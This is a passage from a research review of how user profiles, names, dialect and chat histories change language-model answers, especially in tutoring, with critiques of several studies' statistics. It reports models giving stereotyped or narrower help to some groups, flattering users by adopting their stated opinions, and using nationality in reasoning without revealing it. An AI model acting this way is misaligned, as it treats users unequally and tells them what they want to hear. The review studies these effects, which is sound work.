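| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Adding an advantaged profile lowered Llama 3.2 90B's score by 20 points, and replacing it with a disadvantaged one lowered the score by less than three more. The largest drops from this replacement were about five points, in DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The baseline scores are imprecise because there were only 33 questions, each worth three points. One change marked as significant, in the small model Phi-4-mini, was half a point, or about a sixth of a question.

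Unrelated text can lower a model's score more than a profile does. When Fang and colleagues put a long document exercise before each question and told the model to ignore it, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 63.6% to 41.2%. An unrelated conversation lowered it to 44.0%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69.1% to 52.9% with the exercise and to 43.6% with the conversation. A drop from the baseline therefore does not show that a model reacted to the user's identity. A better control would be a profile of the same length with no social information.

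The comparison between advantaged and disadvantaged users avoids most of this problem because both have a profile. Fang and colleagues also found that the length, reading difficulty and emotional tone of the profiles did not explain the differences in accuracy. The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence that the profiles' content mattered. DeepSeek-R1 used irrelevant details of the user's life in 71% of its errors with disadvantaged profiles and 93% of its errors with advantaged ones.

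However, these results come from detailed portraits of hardship or privilege. When the researchers instead added a line about income, education or disability to shorter profiles, the results did not change significantly for any of three models. This check used only ten profiles, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, the shorter profiles are closer than the detailed portraits to a tutoring prompt with one line saying that the student's family has a low income.

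In a test with 81 short profiles, the effects of religion, gender, age and race differed from model to model. Mistral Large 2 was about six points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users, while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was about three points more accurate for Muslim users. The researchers then rewrote a second test as requests for advice, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women than to men, but the gap was about a third as large when the model reasoned at length before answering. No group got worse results from every model, so switching the model behind a product could change which students are at a disadvantage.

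### Programming problems

Programming offers a cleaner test of whether identity affects technical help, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B 1,055 competition-style programming problems. They compared a neutral prompt with 18 developer profiles that combined nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and experience (one or seven years).

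Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.0% with a profile. It scored lower with each of the 18 profiles than with the neutral prompt, by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference for the Indian, non-binary developer with one year of experience was significant. For this developer, Gemini failed 78 problems that it solved with the neutral prompt, and solved 40 that it failed with the neutral prompt.

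The lower scores of all 18 profiles are weaker evidence than 18 independent comparisons would be, because the researchers ran each prompt once and compared every profile with the same neutral run. If that run scored high by chance, all 18 profiles would appear to do worse. We can roughly estimate the possible error from the 118 problems on which the neutral prompt and the Indian developer's profile gave different results. If chance caused those differences, the score of a single run would vary by about 0.7 points. The average loss of 1.54 points is about twice that, which suggests a small real effect but does not establish one.

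GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems with profiles, but most of the gain seems to come from completing more answers rather than writing better programs. It solved 36.7% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 41.2% on average with a profile, and all 18 differences were significant. However, 275 answers with the neutral prompt and an average of about 203 per profile ran out of space before they were complete, and the reported percentages match a calculation that counts these as failures. Among completed answers, the success rate was 49.6% with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with a profile.

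Some other aspects of the code changed more than its correctness. The maintainability index estimates, on a scale of 0 to 100, how easy a program is to understand and modify. Gemini averaged 75.6 with the neutral prompt. Its average fell by 5 to 10 points for developers with one year of experience and by 2 to 4 points for those with seven. By the paper's scale, two of these effects are large and seven are medium, though its abstract describes them as negligible. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference. The cause of Gemini's lower scores is uncertain. A longer program with more explanation might suit a beginner, and Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues warn that comments in another language could distort the index.

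Gemini included a culturally specific greeting in 65% of its responses, and at least four words in the developer's native language in 32%, although the prompts were in English. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned nationality in 70% of its reasoning traces but in only 17% of its final responses, so a user who saw only the response would usually have no sign that their nationality had been part of the model's reasoning. These rates are probably near the upper end of what different ways of presenting the profile would produce, because the researchers tried five and chose the one that made identity most visible in the output.

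### Identity in the system prompt or the user's message

Neumann and colleagues compared stating a user's identity in the system prompt with stating it in the user's message. They tested six commercial models on 50 groups defined by race, religion, politics, trade union membership, health, or sex and gender. For each group, they told the model that the user was a member and asked for a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups. A program then scored how negative each description was.

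For each group described, the bias score is the gap between the most and the least negative description given to any audience:

Bias for group j = highest negativity across audiences − lowest negativity across audiences

If descriptions of centrists range from 0.1 for one audience to 0.7 for another, the score is 0.6. The researchers averaged the scores over all groups and subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive number in the table means descriptions varied more between audiences when the identity was in the system prompt.

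| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |

When the system prompt said the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists maintain a status quo that exploits workers. When it said the user was a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lack courage. When users stated the same identities in their own messages, the model described centrists neutrally to both, as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

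However, the two versions differed in content as well as position. The system prompt stated the user's identity and instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The user's message stated only the identity, as in "I am a socialist". A hostile account of centrists is an understandable response to an instruction to stay true to a socialist identity. Some models wrote as if they had the identity themselves, opening with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition".

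The figure of 0.335 therefore measures the effects of position and instruction together. To separate them, researchers would need to test two more versions, one with the identity alone in the system prompt and one with the identity and the instruction in the user's message. This matters for products because a developer can keep a profile in the system prompt and change the instruction given with it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI gave the opposite instruction, telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to nearly all requests.

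Neumann and colleagues also tested decisions. In 40 scenarios on subjects such as healthcare, disaster relief and educational opportunities, the model ranked four cases by priority. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of cases that two rankings put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In one scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message stated that the user was Black. When the system prompt stated this instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and imitated Black American speech. One of the six pairs of cases changed order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

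When the prompt stated the user's identity, putting it in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than putting it in the user message, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the user message had the larger effect in the larger models. The rankings show that the priority a model gives to other people can depend on who is asking. They do not show that any user received less, because the user was not one of the four cases ranked.

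### Advice, explanations and opinions

The largest changes appear in answers to questions with no single correct answer. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a profile, retrieved past conversations, both or neither. They measured how well a model keeps irrelevant personal details out of factual answers, what share of the options useful to the user its advice includes, and how balanced its assessment of a thinker or theory remains when the profile states a preference on the subject. The table shows averages over all the models on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean that personal information changed the answers more.

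| Measure | Neither | Profile | Past conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Remaining balanced | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

Profiles had a larger effect than past conversations on all three measures. The difference was greatest for irrelevant details, where a statistical analysis found a very large effect for the profile and none for the conversations. The researchers had chosen conversations that were related to the question but did not help answer it. Including both the profile and the conversations was not much worse than including the profile alone.

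The irrelevant details often resembled clumsy teaching. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then compared it to crime statistics. It explained a balance sheet to a student who was a new parent, then suggested counselling. Another model turned a definition of the time value of money into savings advice for an intern with a low income. The definitions were correct, and a student might welcome a familiar comparison. But a student who asks for a definition and gets advice about poverty learns what personal information the system has, and perhaps what assumptions shaped its answer.

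The missing options are more serious because the user cannot see them. When users asked how to earn extra income, models steered those aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts and freelance photography. Models were less likely to suggest consulting to users in poor physical health. These stereotyped responses resemble careers advice that a school assistant might give. The evidence for these patterns is weaker than for the overall narrowing because it comes from one question. Wang and colleagues also tested 42 options against several characteristics at the 5% threshold, so chance could explain some of the differences.

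The loss of balance has a different cause. Besides demographic facts, each profile included a free-text preference, for example that the user favours scientific realism and dismisses a rival theory. When the researchers reversed the preference and left the rest of the profile alone, 94.8% of the responses switched sides. The models were following the user's stated opinion, not a stereotype about the user's group. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. It matters in teaching because a student's stated opinion may be the mistake that a tutor should correct.

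The scoring probably exaggerates this effect. An LLM judge gave the lowest mark to any answer that explicitly mentioned the preference, even if the assessment that followed was fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49 even with no personal information, when it had no preference to follow. Some scores also differed greatly between the main results and a separate check on how many past conversations to include, under nominally the same conditions. With a profile and three conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79 for avoiding irrelevant details in the main results and 20 in the check, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16 and 51. The scores of individual models therefore deserve little weight. The overall finding that profiles lower scores is more reliable, because adding a profile lowered all three scores in all 13 models.

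Human raters did not consider the changed answers worse. On a five-point scale, usefulness ratings rose from 3.1 without a profile to 3.4 with one for factual questions, and from 3.9 to 4.1 for assessments of thinkers and theories. Ratings for advice fell only from 4.6 to 4.5, although the advice given with a profile left out about half of the useful options included without one. Students' satisfaction ratings would probably not reflect such omissions either.

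### Where the effect is large, and whether newer models differ

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between tasks because they also tested general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Profiles lowered accuracy on these questions by at most 4.3%, far less than they changed the framing or range of the other answers. Similarly, in the programming experiment, Gemini's greetings and maintainability scores changed much more than its success rate. When a question has a correct answer, a model can adapt its response only so far without making a mistake. Fractions problems have correct answers too, but a tutoring model can still vary the example, the number of steps and the difficulty of the next problem. Tests of accuracy alone could therefore miss most of what a profile changes in tutoring.

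Neither newer nor larger models are consistently less affected. On the test of emotional understanding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost two to three points when it received a profile, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 11 to 14. In Neumann and colleagues' experiment, the larger model from each company reacted more strongly to identity in the system prompt. In Wang and colleagues' results, the largest Qwen3 model avoided irrelevant details better than the smallest (60.0 against 46.8), but GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini on all three measures. One possible reason is that more capable models are better both at ignoring useless information and at adapting when told to, so the result depends on the instructions in the prompt.

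The extreme gap in Claude 3 Opus may no longer exist. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested lost only a little accuracy, which is encouraging, but those figures are averages over many kinds of user. Some users could still see a loss as large as the one for the less educated Iranian user. To find out whether a current model still has such a gap, researchers would have to report its accuracy separately by education, language and country.

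## Whether names, dialect and stated identity give the same result

Most of the experiments above stated the user's identity or described it in a biography. Many other audits use names, which are easy to swap and common in real chats. Two large studies from January 2026 gave models the same identities through different cues. Stated identity often produced clear differences between groups, while names and chat histories usually produced small ones or none. A test with names therefore may not show how a model treats a student whose profile states her race.

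### One identity, four cues

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, covers 14.8 million prompts sent to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts ask whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether a practice such as unpaid overtime is illegal. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a number. The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender.

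They signalled that a user was Black or White in four ways:

- A line labelled as memory gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists with little overlap.
- The same kind of line stated the identity, as in "User is a Black male".
- An earlier conversation by a real Black or White user came before the question. These conversations came from two collections.
- The question itself was in African American English, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". GPT-5 nano translated the questions, and a native speaker checked them.

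For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average baseline answer from the average answer with the cue to get that cue's shift. They then calculated how closely the shifts from two cues were correlated across thousands of questions. A correlation of 1 means the shifts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Two lists of Black-associated names shifted the answers in almost identical ways, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and stated identity, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Changing the group from Black to White while keeping the same cue gave a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for changing the cue within the same group. On these figures, the type of cue affected the answers more than the group it signalled.

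### The shared baseline

These correlations are too high because every shift is calculated by subtracting the same baseline. The programming experiment had a similar problem because it compared all 18 profiles with one neutral run. Suppose a model answers yes to a borderline question half the time but happens to answer no in the baseline run. Every cue will then seem to have pushed the answer toward yes, so the shifts will agree even if no cue had any effect.

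The strength of this false agreement depends on how many answers go into each average. For every baseline answer, there were 100 answers with Black-associated names from each list, and 100 with Black users' chat histories from each collection. Stated identity had 11 wordings for Black users and 8 for White users, and dialect had a single version. If a model ignores the cues, and the random variance of one answer is s², a shift based on m cued answers has a variance of s²(1 + 1/m). Any two shifts also share the baseline's variance, s². The correlation between shifts based on m and n cued answers is therefore:

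r = 1 ÷ √((1 + 1/m)(1 + 1/n))

The table compares the reported correlations with the values this formula gives.

| Comparison | Reported | If the model ignored every cue |
|---|---|---|
| Two lists of names, same group | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two collections of chat histories, same group | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Names and stated identity, same group | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Dialect and the other cues, same group | 0.49 | 0.68–0.70 |
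| Black and White users, names | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black and White users, stated identity | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The near-perfect agreement between lists of names, and between Black and White users, does not show that the model responded to the cues consistently, because the same agreement would appear if the cues had no effect on its answers. The correlations between different kinds of cue are lower than chance alone would make them, which suggests that those cues changed the answers in different ways.

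Tonneau and colleagues tested the correlations in several ways, but none of their tests removes the shared baseline. They showed that the shifts varied between questions, with a standard deviation of at least 0.14. But a single yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 0.14 even when a model says yes 98% of the time. They also tried other measures of similarity, but these use the same subtracted baseline. When they repeated the calculation for separate runs, each run used one baseline for all cues. They argue that sharing a baseline is harmless because its effect is constant across cues. That is true of an error that is the same for every question, but random errors differ from question to question. Using a separate set of baseline answers for each cue would solve the problem.

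Other figures in the paper support the main conclusion without subtracting a baseline. In a smaller test of GPT-5.2, with 150 questions per task, the average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600, or about 15% higher, across seven sets of cues and the version with no cue. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2's salaries for Black users ranged from 0.1% below to 1.8% above those for White users, depending on the cue. Some of the variation in the smaller test probably comes from the extra text rather than the identity, since the chat histories made the prompts several times longer.

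### When the cue reverses the result

A school that audits a tutor will want to know which group gets better answers. Tonneau and colleagues compared Black and White users by dividing the average result for Black users by the average for White users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, and both differences were statistically significant. Cues also disagreed in eight of the nine combinations on whether women or men were favoured.

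The ratios were mostly close to 1. For legal questions, GPT-5.2's ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02, and the widest range for any combination was from 0.92 to 1.01. When true differences are this small, the choice of cue can easily determine which group appears favoured.

A test with only one cue would differ from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The researchers describe these as tests that would misstate the direction of the difference, but the count includes tests that found no difference. Three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, so names strongly influenced the majority result. That partly explains why names rarely differed from it, while dialect differed in six of nine combinations. Dialect also had no White equivalent, so its ratio compares African American English with standard English.

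### What the model recognises

These differences arise partly because models often fail to connect an implicit cue with a group. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess from the prompt whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows the percentage of prompts with a Black cue where the model guessed Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
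| Stated identity | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names | 4.7–11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6–35.6 |
| Chat histories | 0.1–1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The model's guesses about users predicted some answers better than the cues did. With the question, the cued race and the reading level held constant, GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it guessed were Black than to users it guessed were White. The cued race made a difference of $238. However, a guess made on request may differ from whatever the model uses when it gives advice.

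A cue can also affect a model's answer without the model recognizing the user's identity. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, but it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in African American English. The wording itself must have affected the answer. A tutor could therefore treat students differently because of how they write, even if it failed every test of whether it can identify their race.

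Cues can also work in opposite directions. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B left more requests uncompleted when users said they were Black than when they said they were White, but that the use of African American English almost removed this gap.

Chat histories seem to affect answers mainly through their topics. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, placed advice questions after more than 34,000 real conversations and gave them to three open models. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while those about job searches or tight budgets lowered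 it.

The researchers then compared pairs of users. When two users had discussed the same topic, Gemma 3 12B's recommendations differed by an average of $1,494 if they belonged to the same group and $1,508 if they did not. When the topics differed, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681. Discussing different topics therefore added more than $170 to the average difference, while belonging to different groups added at most $14.

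Groups differ in what they talk about, and this can affect the answers they get. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain their slightly lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that accounting for topic reduced the apparent influence of demographic facts by about 14%. A student who has asked a chatbot about part-time jobs could later get different advice because of that topic, even if the model has inferred nothing about family income.

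### Why stated identity has a larger effect

The second large study used more cues and a wider range of tasks. For *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) collected about 10.5 million responses from seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They defined each of ten user types by a single characteristic, using three genders, four racial or ethnic groups and three age bands.

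Each model received the characteristic through six cues: a name in the system prompt or in the user's message, a statement of identity in either place, and a chat history from a real person or from a language model playing one. The 1,666 questions covered health, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. They also included medical claims to check, personal disputes from Reddit to judge, and requests for political writing.

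Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between answers given under different cues. This doesn't show that the cues are interchangeable, because the correlations are between the answers themselves, without a baseline subtracted. If most questions get the same answer whoever asks, the answers under any two cues will be highly correlated, even if the cues have no effect.

The differences between groups are more informative. When users stated their identity in their own message, the researchers found significant differences between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and characteristic. They found them in nine with real chat histories and in only one with names in the system prompt. That one may be chance, given that they ran 144 such tests. When the system prompt stated the user's identity, the paper's comparisons between pairs of groups show significant differences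 in ten combinations.

The sizes of the differences follow a similar order. The first three rows of the table show how much higher the result was for the first group than the second. The last row shows how much more often the models agreed with the Reddit community's verdict.

| Difference | Stated in user's message | Stated in system prompt | Real chat history | Name in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
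| Told to seek medical care, aged 55+ and 18–34 | 13.1 points | 10.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Told to seek medical care, Black and White | 8.9 points | 5.3 points | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Recommended salary, aged 55+ and 18–34 | $7,849 | $5,286 | −$177 | $78 |
| Agreement on disputes, men and non-binary people | 7.1 points | 2.8 points | 1.7 points | −0.1 points |

Some of the age difference in medical advice could be reasonable, since the same symptom can be more dangerous in an older person. However, doctors had checked that the correct answers did not depend on the user's background. The salary difference is harder to defend because the questions already stated the applicant's qualifications and experience.

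On the Reddit disputes, the direction of the racial gap also changed. Agreement with the community was 4.0 points higher for White users than for Black users when users stated their race in the message, and 1.1 points higher when the system prompt stated it. With real chat histories, agreement was 1.2 points lower for White users.

Weeber and colleagues suggest two reasons why explicit statements have more effect. Models do not seem to connect a name or chat history with the same internal representation as a stated identity, and they may treat a statement such as "I am Black" as a request to take that fact into account. The recognition rates in the table above fit the first explanation. The second is plausible because people rarely mention something about themselves before a question unless they think it is relevant, but the study did not test it directly.

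The researchers also think a fact in the user's message has more effect than one in the system prompt because it comes later. Neumann and colleagues had found the opposite in most of their comparisons, but their system prompt also told the model to stay true to the user's identity. The system prompts in this study only stated the identity or asked for a reply to such a person. This difference suggests that the instruction caused at least part of Neumann and colleagues' larger effects, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

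### Which cue matches a user profile

Weeber and colleagues warn that explicit cues may exaggerate how much models adapt to users in practice. Few people state their race when they ask about a rash, but every conversation has a history after the first message. This is a good reason to prefer tests with real conversations when studying ordinary chats.

Profile injection is different because the software states the user's identity for them. When a tutoring product copies a field from a student's record into the prompt, it adds a line almost exactly like "The user's gender is female", even though people don't naturally talk that way. The results for identity stated in the system prompt are therefore the closest match to profile injection in either study. An audit that used only names would have missed most of these results, including the gap of more than five points in medical advice between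 Black and White users.

Names also seem to be a weaker cue in education. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) found that names affected essay feedback less, and less consistently, than stated identity did. Zhao and colleagues include a names-only version in their tutoring simulations. Names are still the right cue to test for a product that gives the model a student's name and no other personal details.

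There is some evidence that written profiles also reproduce the variety of answers that real users get. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste the same questions into their own accounts. Without any user information, the models included Tesla in 93% of their lists of recommended companies, compared with 35% of the lists real users received. The researchers then simulated users by adding either written profiles or past chats. Profiles came closest to the real variety of recommendations, and often exceeded it. But equally varied recommendations can still differ in content, and the comparison does not show whether simulated groups differ in the same ways as real ones.

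Whether a profile and a conversation have the same effect also depends on the model. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) gave open models the same facts about 1,000 simulated users, either as a profile or through a conversation about careers, then asked about workplace values. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, gave the most consistent answers. But the simulated users mentioned most of their characteristics outright, so the conversations were closer to stated identity than to the indirect cues in real chat histories.

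A tutor may receive several cues at once, such as a stated first language, a name and a student's own writing. Neither of the two large studies combined cues, so their results cannot show whether stated information outweighs the other cues or adds to them. Nearly all their tasks required a yes, a no or a number rather than an explanation.

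## Experiments on explanations chosen and written for students

A model has more room to adapt an explanation than a yes-or-no answer, because it can change the difficulty, the examples or the number of steps and still be correct. Two studies tested how models adapt explanations when a prompt describes a student. In both, income affected the difficulty of explanations more consistently than race or gender did. It is less clear that these differences harm students, because the models had to judge a student's level from little more than identity, and neither study tested whether anyone learned from the explanations.

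### Choosing an explanation and writing one

In the selection task, the model receives a short description of a student and several ready-made explanations of different difficulty, in random order. It replies with the explanation that suits the student best, and the score is the average difficulty level it chooses. This resembles a product that picks lessons from a library. In the writing task, which resembles an ordinary chat with a tutor, the model writes its own explanation for the student, and the score is the text's readability grade.

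The meaning of a "level" depends on the texts. Weissburg and colleagues took most of theirs from News in Levels, a website that publishes each news story in three versions for people learning English. A higher level there means harder English about the same event. They also used two sets of explanations written by GPT-4o and a video series from the magazine *WIRED*, in which an expert explains a subject to five people, from a child to a fellow expert.

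Their fifth set, MATH-50, contains competition problems with solutions at five levels, with different problems at each level. One of the easiest in intermediate algebra is to find the positive whole number n that makes n/2 + 18/n smallest (the answer is 6). One of the hardest is to find the remainder when one polynomial is divided by another. Choosing a lower level in MATH-50 therefore gives the student easier mathematics, not just easier English as in News in Levels.

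### One attribute at a time

Weissburg and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it at NAACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in April 2025. It was the first large test of this kind, with nine models and over 17,000 explanations. That total counts two small sets ten times, once for each random order, so there were about 15,300 different explanations. The researchers ran only GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B on every main test. Each prompt gave one fact about the student, from a list of 27 covering race or ethnicity, sex or gender, disability, religion, national origin and income.

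Income had the highest Mean Absolute Bias. Income and disability had the highest Maximum Difference Bias, and religion also scored high. Sex and race scored lowest on both measures. This ranking is weak evidence about the size of the gaps because of how the two scores are calculated.

Weissburg and colleagues also described some students by ability, as beginner, average or expert. In nearly all the experiments, the pattern across income levels closely matched the pattern across these three descriptions. The models treated a low-income student much like a beginner and a high-income student much like an expert, although income is not a measure of what a student knows.

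The direction of the differences depended on the task. All three main models followed common stereotypes about disability, income and national origin when writing explanations, but Gemini and Llama went against stereotypes for every attribute when selecting them. GPT-4o chose harder news stories for disabled students than for others and easier ones for female students than for male students, but both patterns reversed when it wrote its own explanations. A product that picks lessons and explains them could therefore underestimate a group in one feature and overestimate it in the other.

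Some of these reversals may come from the selection task. Several models chose easier texts than expected for students described as experts. When the researchers asked GPT-4o why, it replied that advanced students are best suited to "high-level" explanations. It may have treated the simple texts as broad overviews. If a model does not reliably give experts the hardest text, its choices for other students are difficult to interpret. The writing task did not have this problem, since readability grades rose in the expected order from child to expert.

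The explanations also changed in content, which neither score measures. GPT-4o used a swap of apples for oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, but mentioned international business and investments to a high-income student. It described plumbing to a Christian student as a way to look after God's resources. All the models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the prompt was in English and every other group received answers in English. A Hispanic student who does not read Spanish could not use such an answer, which is a clearer harm than a change in sentence length.

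### Combined profiles in India and the United States

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test of one attribute at a time and reported similar scores. They then gave four models full profiles, such as that of a low-income man from the General caste category who attends an Indian Institute of Technology (IIT), comes from a large city and went to an English-language school. They sampled 100 profiles for India from 5,184 possible combinations and 100 for the United States from 4,860.

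For the selection task, the models chose among MATH-50 problems. For the writing task, they explained 21 MATH-50 problems and 50 JEEBench problems to each student. JEEBench contains mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. After correction for multiple comparisons, 209 of the 928 differences between groups were statistically significant.

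The table shows the gap in readability grade between explanations written for high-income and low-income students, calculated from the study's averages. Wherever the gap was significant, high-income students received the more complex text.

| Model | India, MATH-50 | India, JEEBench | US, MATH-50 | US, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
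| GPT-4o mini | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.6 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Gupta and colleagues report a significant effect of income in every model, dataset and country, but GPT-OSS 20B showed a significant income gap in only one of its four writing tests and in none of its selection tests. They give effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.21 to 0.81, though in their full results the comparisons between high and low income range from 0.14 to 1.11. Both 0.81 and 1.11 come from a version of the selection task in which Qwen played the student. In the versions where the model acted as a teacher, which are closer to tutoring, the largest effect was 0.77.

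On the Indian JEEBench problems, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.11 for high-income students and 10.68 for low-income students, a gap of 0.43 grades. Making every sentence one or two words longer would produce about the same gap, and a student would probably not notice it in a single answer. Qwen's gaps of more than a grade are easier to notice, though they could also come from wording alone.

**Language of schooling.** Qwen's JEEBench explanations were 0.63 grades simpler for Indian students who had attended school in Hindi or a regional language than for those who had attended school in English (d = 0.26). GPT-OSS showed a smaller gap on MATH-50 (d = 0.14), and the two GPT-4o models showed no significant gap when they wrote explanations. Gupta and colleagues say that language had the largest single effect in India and that students from English-language schools received all of the most complex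 explanations. Their detailed results support neither claim. Qwen's income gap on the same problems was about twice its language gap, and its two most complex explanations for Indian students went to students from Hindi or regional-language schools.

GPT-4o mini wrote simpler explanations for disabled students, with a gap of 0.76 grades for Americans on JEEBench (d = 0.38) and 0.50 for Indians (d = 0.25). GPT-OSS wrote more complex explanations for disabled students in all four writing tests, and Qwen's few significant differences were small and went in both directions. Simpler sentences might help some disabled students, but the profiles said only "disabled", without specifying whether the student was blind, had dyslexia or used a wheelchair.

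**College.** Qwen and both GPT-4o models wrote more complex explanations for Ivy League students than for other American students. Students at historically Black colleges received simpler explanations only in comparison with Ivy League students, so the results show an advantage for the Ivy League rather than the penalty for historically Black colleges that the study describes. On JEEBench, GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged a grade level of 10.89 both for students at historically Black colleges and for those at leading state universities.

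### Race, gender and caste

Race, gender and caste mostly made no significant difference after the correction. Differences between men and women were significant only in Qwen's results, although several models wrote simpler text for non-binary students. The caste profiles used the categories in the Indian government's system for reserving college places: General, Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. GPT-4o mini's JEEBench explanations for General and Scheduled Caste students were almost identical in difficulty (d = 0.00).

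The full results for race are less reassuring than this summary. Explanations for Black and White Americans differed significantly in five of the eight writing tests. Black students received simpler text in four of these, with effects of 0.15 to 0.24, and White students received simpler text in the fifth, from GPT-OSS.

These gaps might not come from race. Each racial group had only 16 or 17 profiles, so the White profiles could include more high-income or Ivy League students by chance. The significance tests treated every explanation as independent, which makes such an imbalance look like strong evidence of an effect of race. All four models received the same profiles, so agreement between them would not rule out an imbalance.

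Some other results suggest that the mix of profiles mattered. Among American students, GPT-4o gave Native American students the most complex JEEBench explanations. Qwen and GPT-4o mini wrote simpler text for students at private colleges than for students at community colleges. No common stereotype predicts either pattern. The income results are more reliable because each income level had at least 25 profiles and income also mattered when the researchers varied it alone.

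### Whether disadvantages add up or multiply

Gupta and colleagues report a gap of 2.55 grades between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. They conclude that disadvantages compound "non-additively", meaning that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. But finding that the combined gap is larger than any single gap does not show this, because effects that add up would also produce a larger combined gap.

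GPT-4o mini's JEEBench results allow a rough check of whether the gaps for separate attributes add together. The largest significant gaps for each attribute sum to 2.4 grades for Indian students and 3.3 for Americans. A total gap of 2.55 is therefore about equal to the Indian sum and smaller than the American one.

The effect of disability does not consistently grow with caste disadvantage either. Disabled students from the Scheduled Tribes received explanations 1.06 grades simpler than other students in the same category. The gap was 0.74 grades for General students, 0.68 for Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for the Scheduled Castes, so two of the disadvantaged categories had smaller gaps than the General category.

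Even if the effects of each attribute only add together, a disabled, low-income student from a less selective college could receive much simpler text than a test of any one attribute would suggest. A school that tests a tutor's responses to income and disability separately would therefore underestimate the difference for students who are both low-income and disabled.

### One circuit problem explained to two students

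Qwen wrote the two circuit explanations mentioned earlier, which Gupta and colleagues scored at grades 18.66 and 8.42. In the problem they explain, a lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt supply. The lamp uses 500 watts at 100 volts, and the student must find the phase angle, or how far the current is out of step with the supply voltage.

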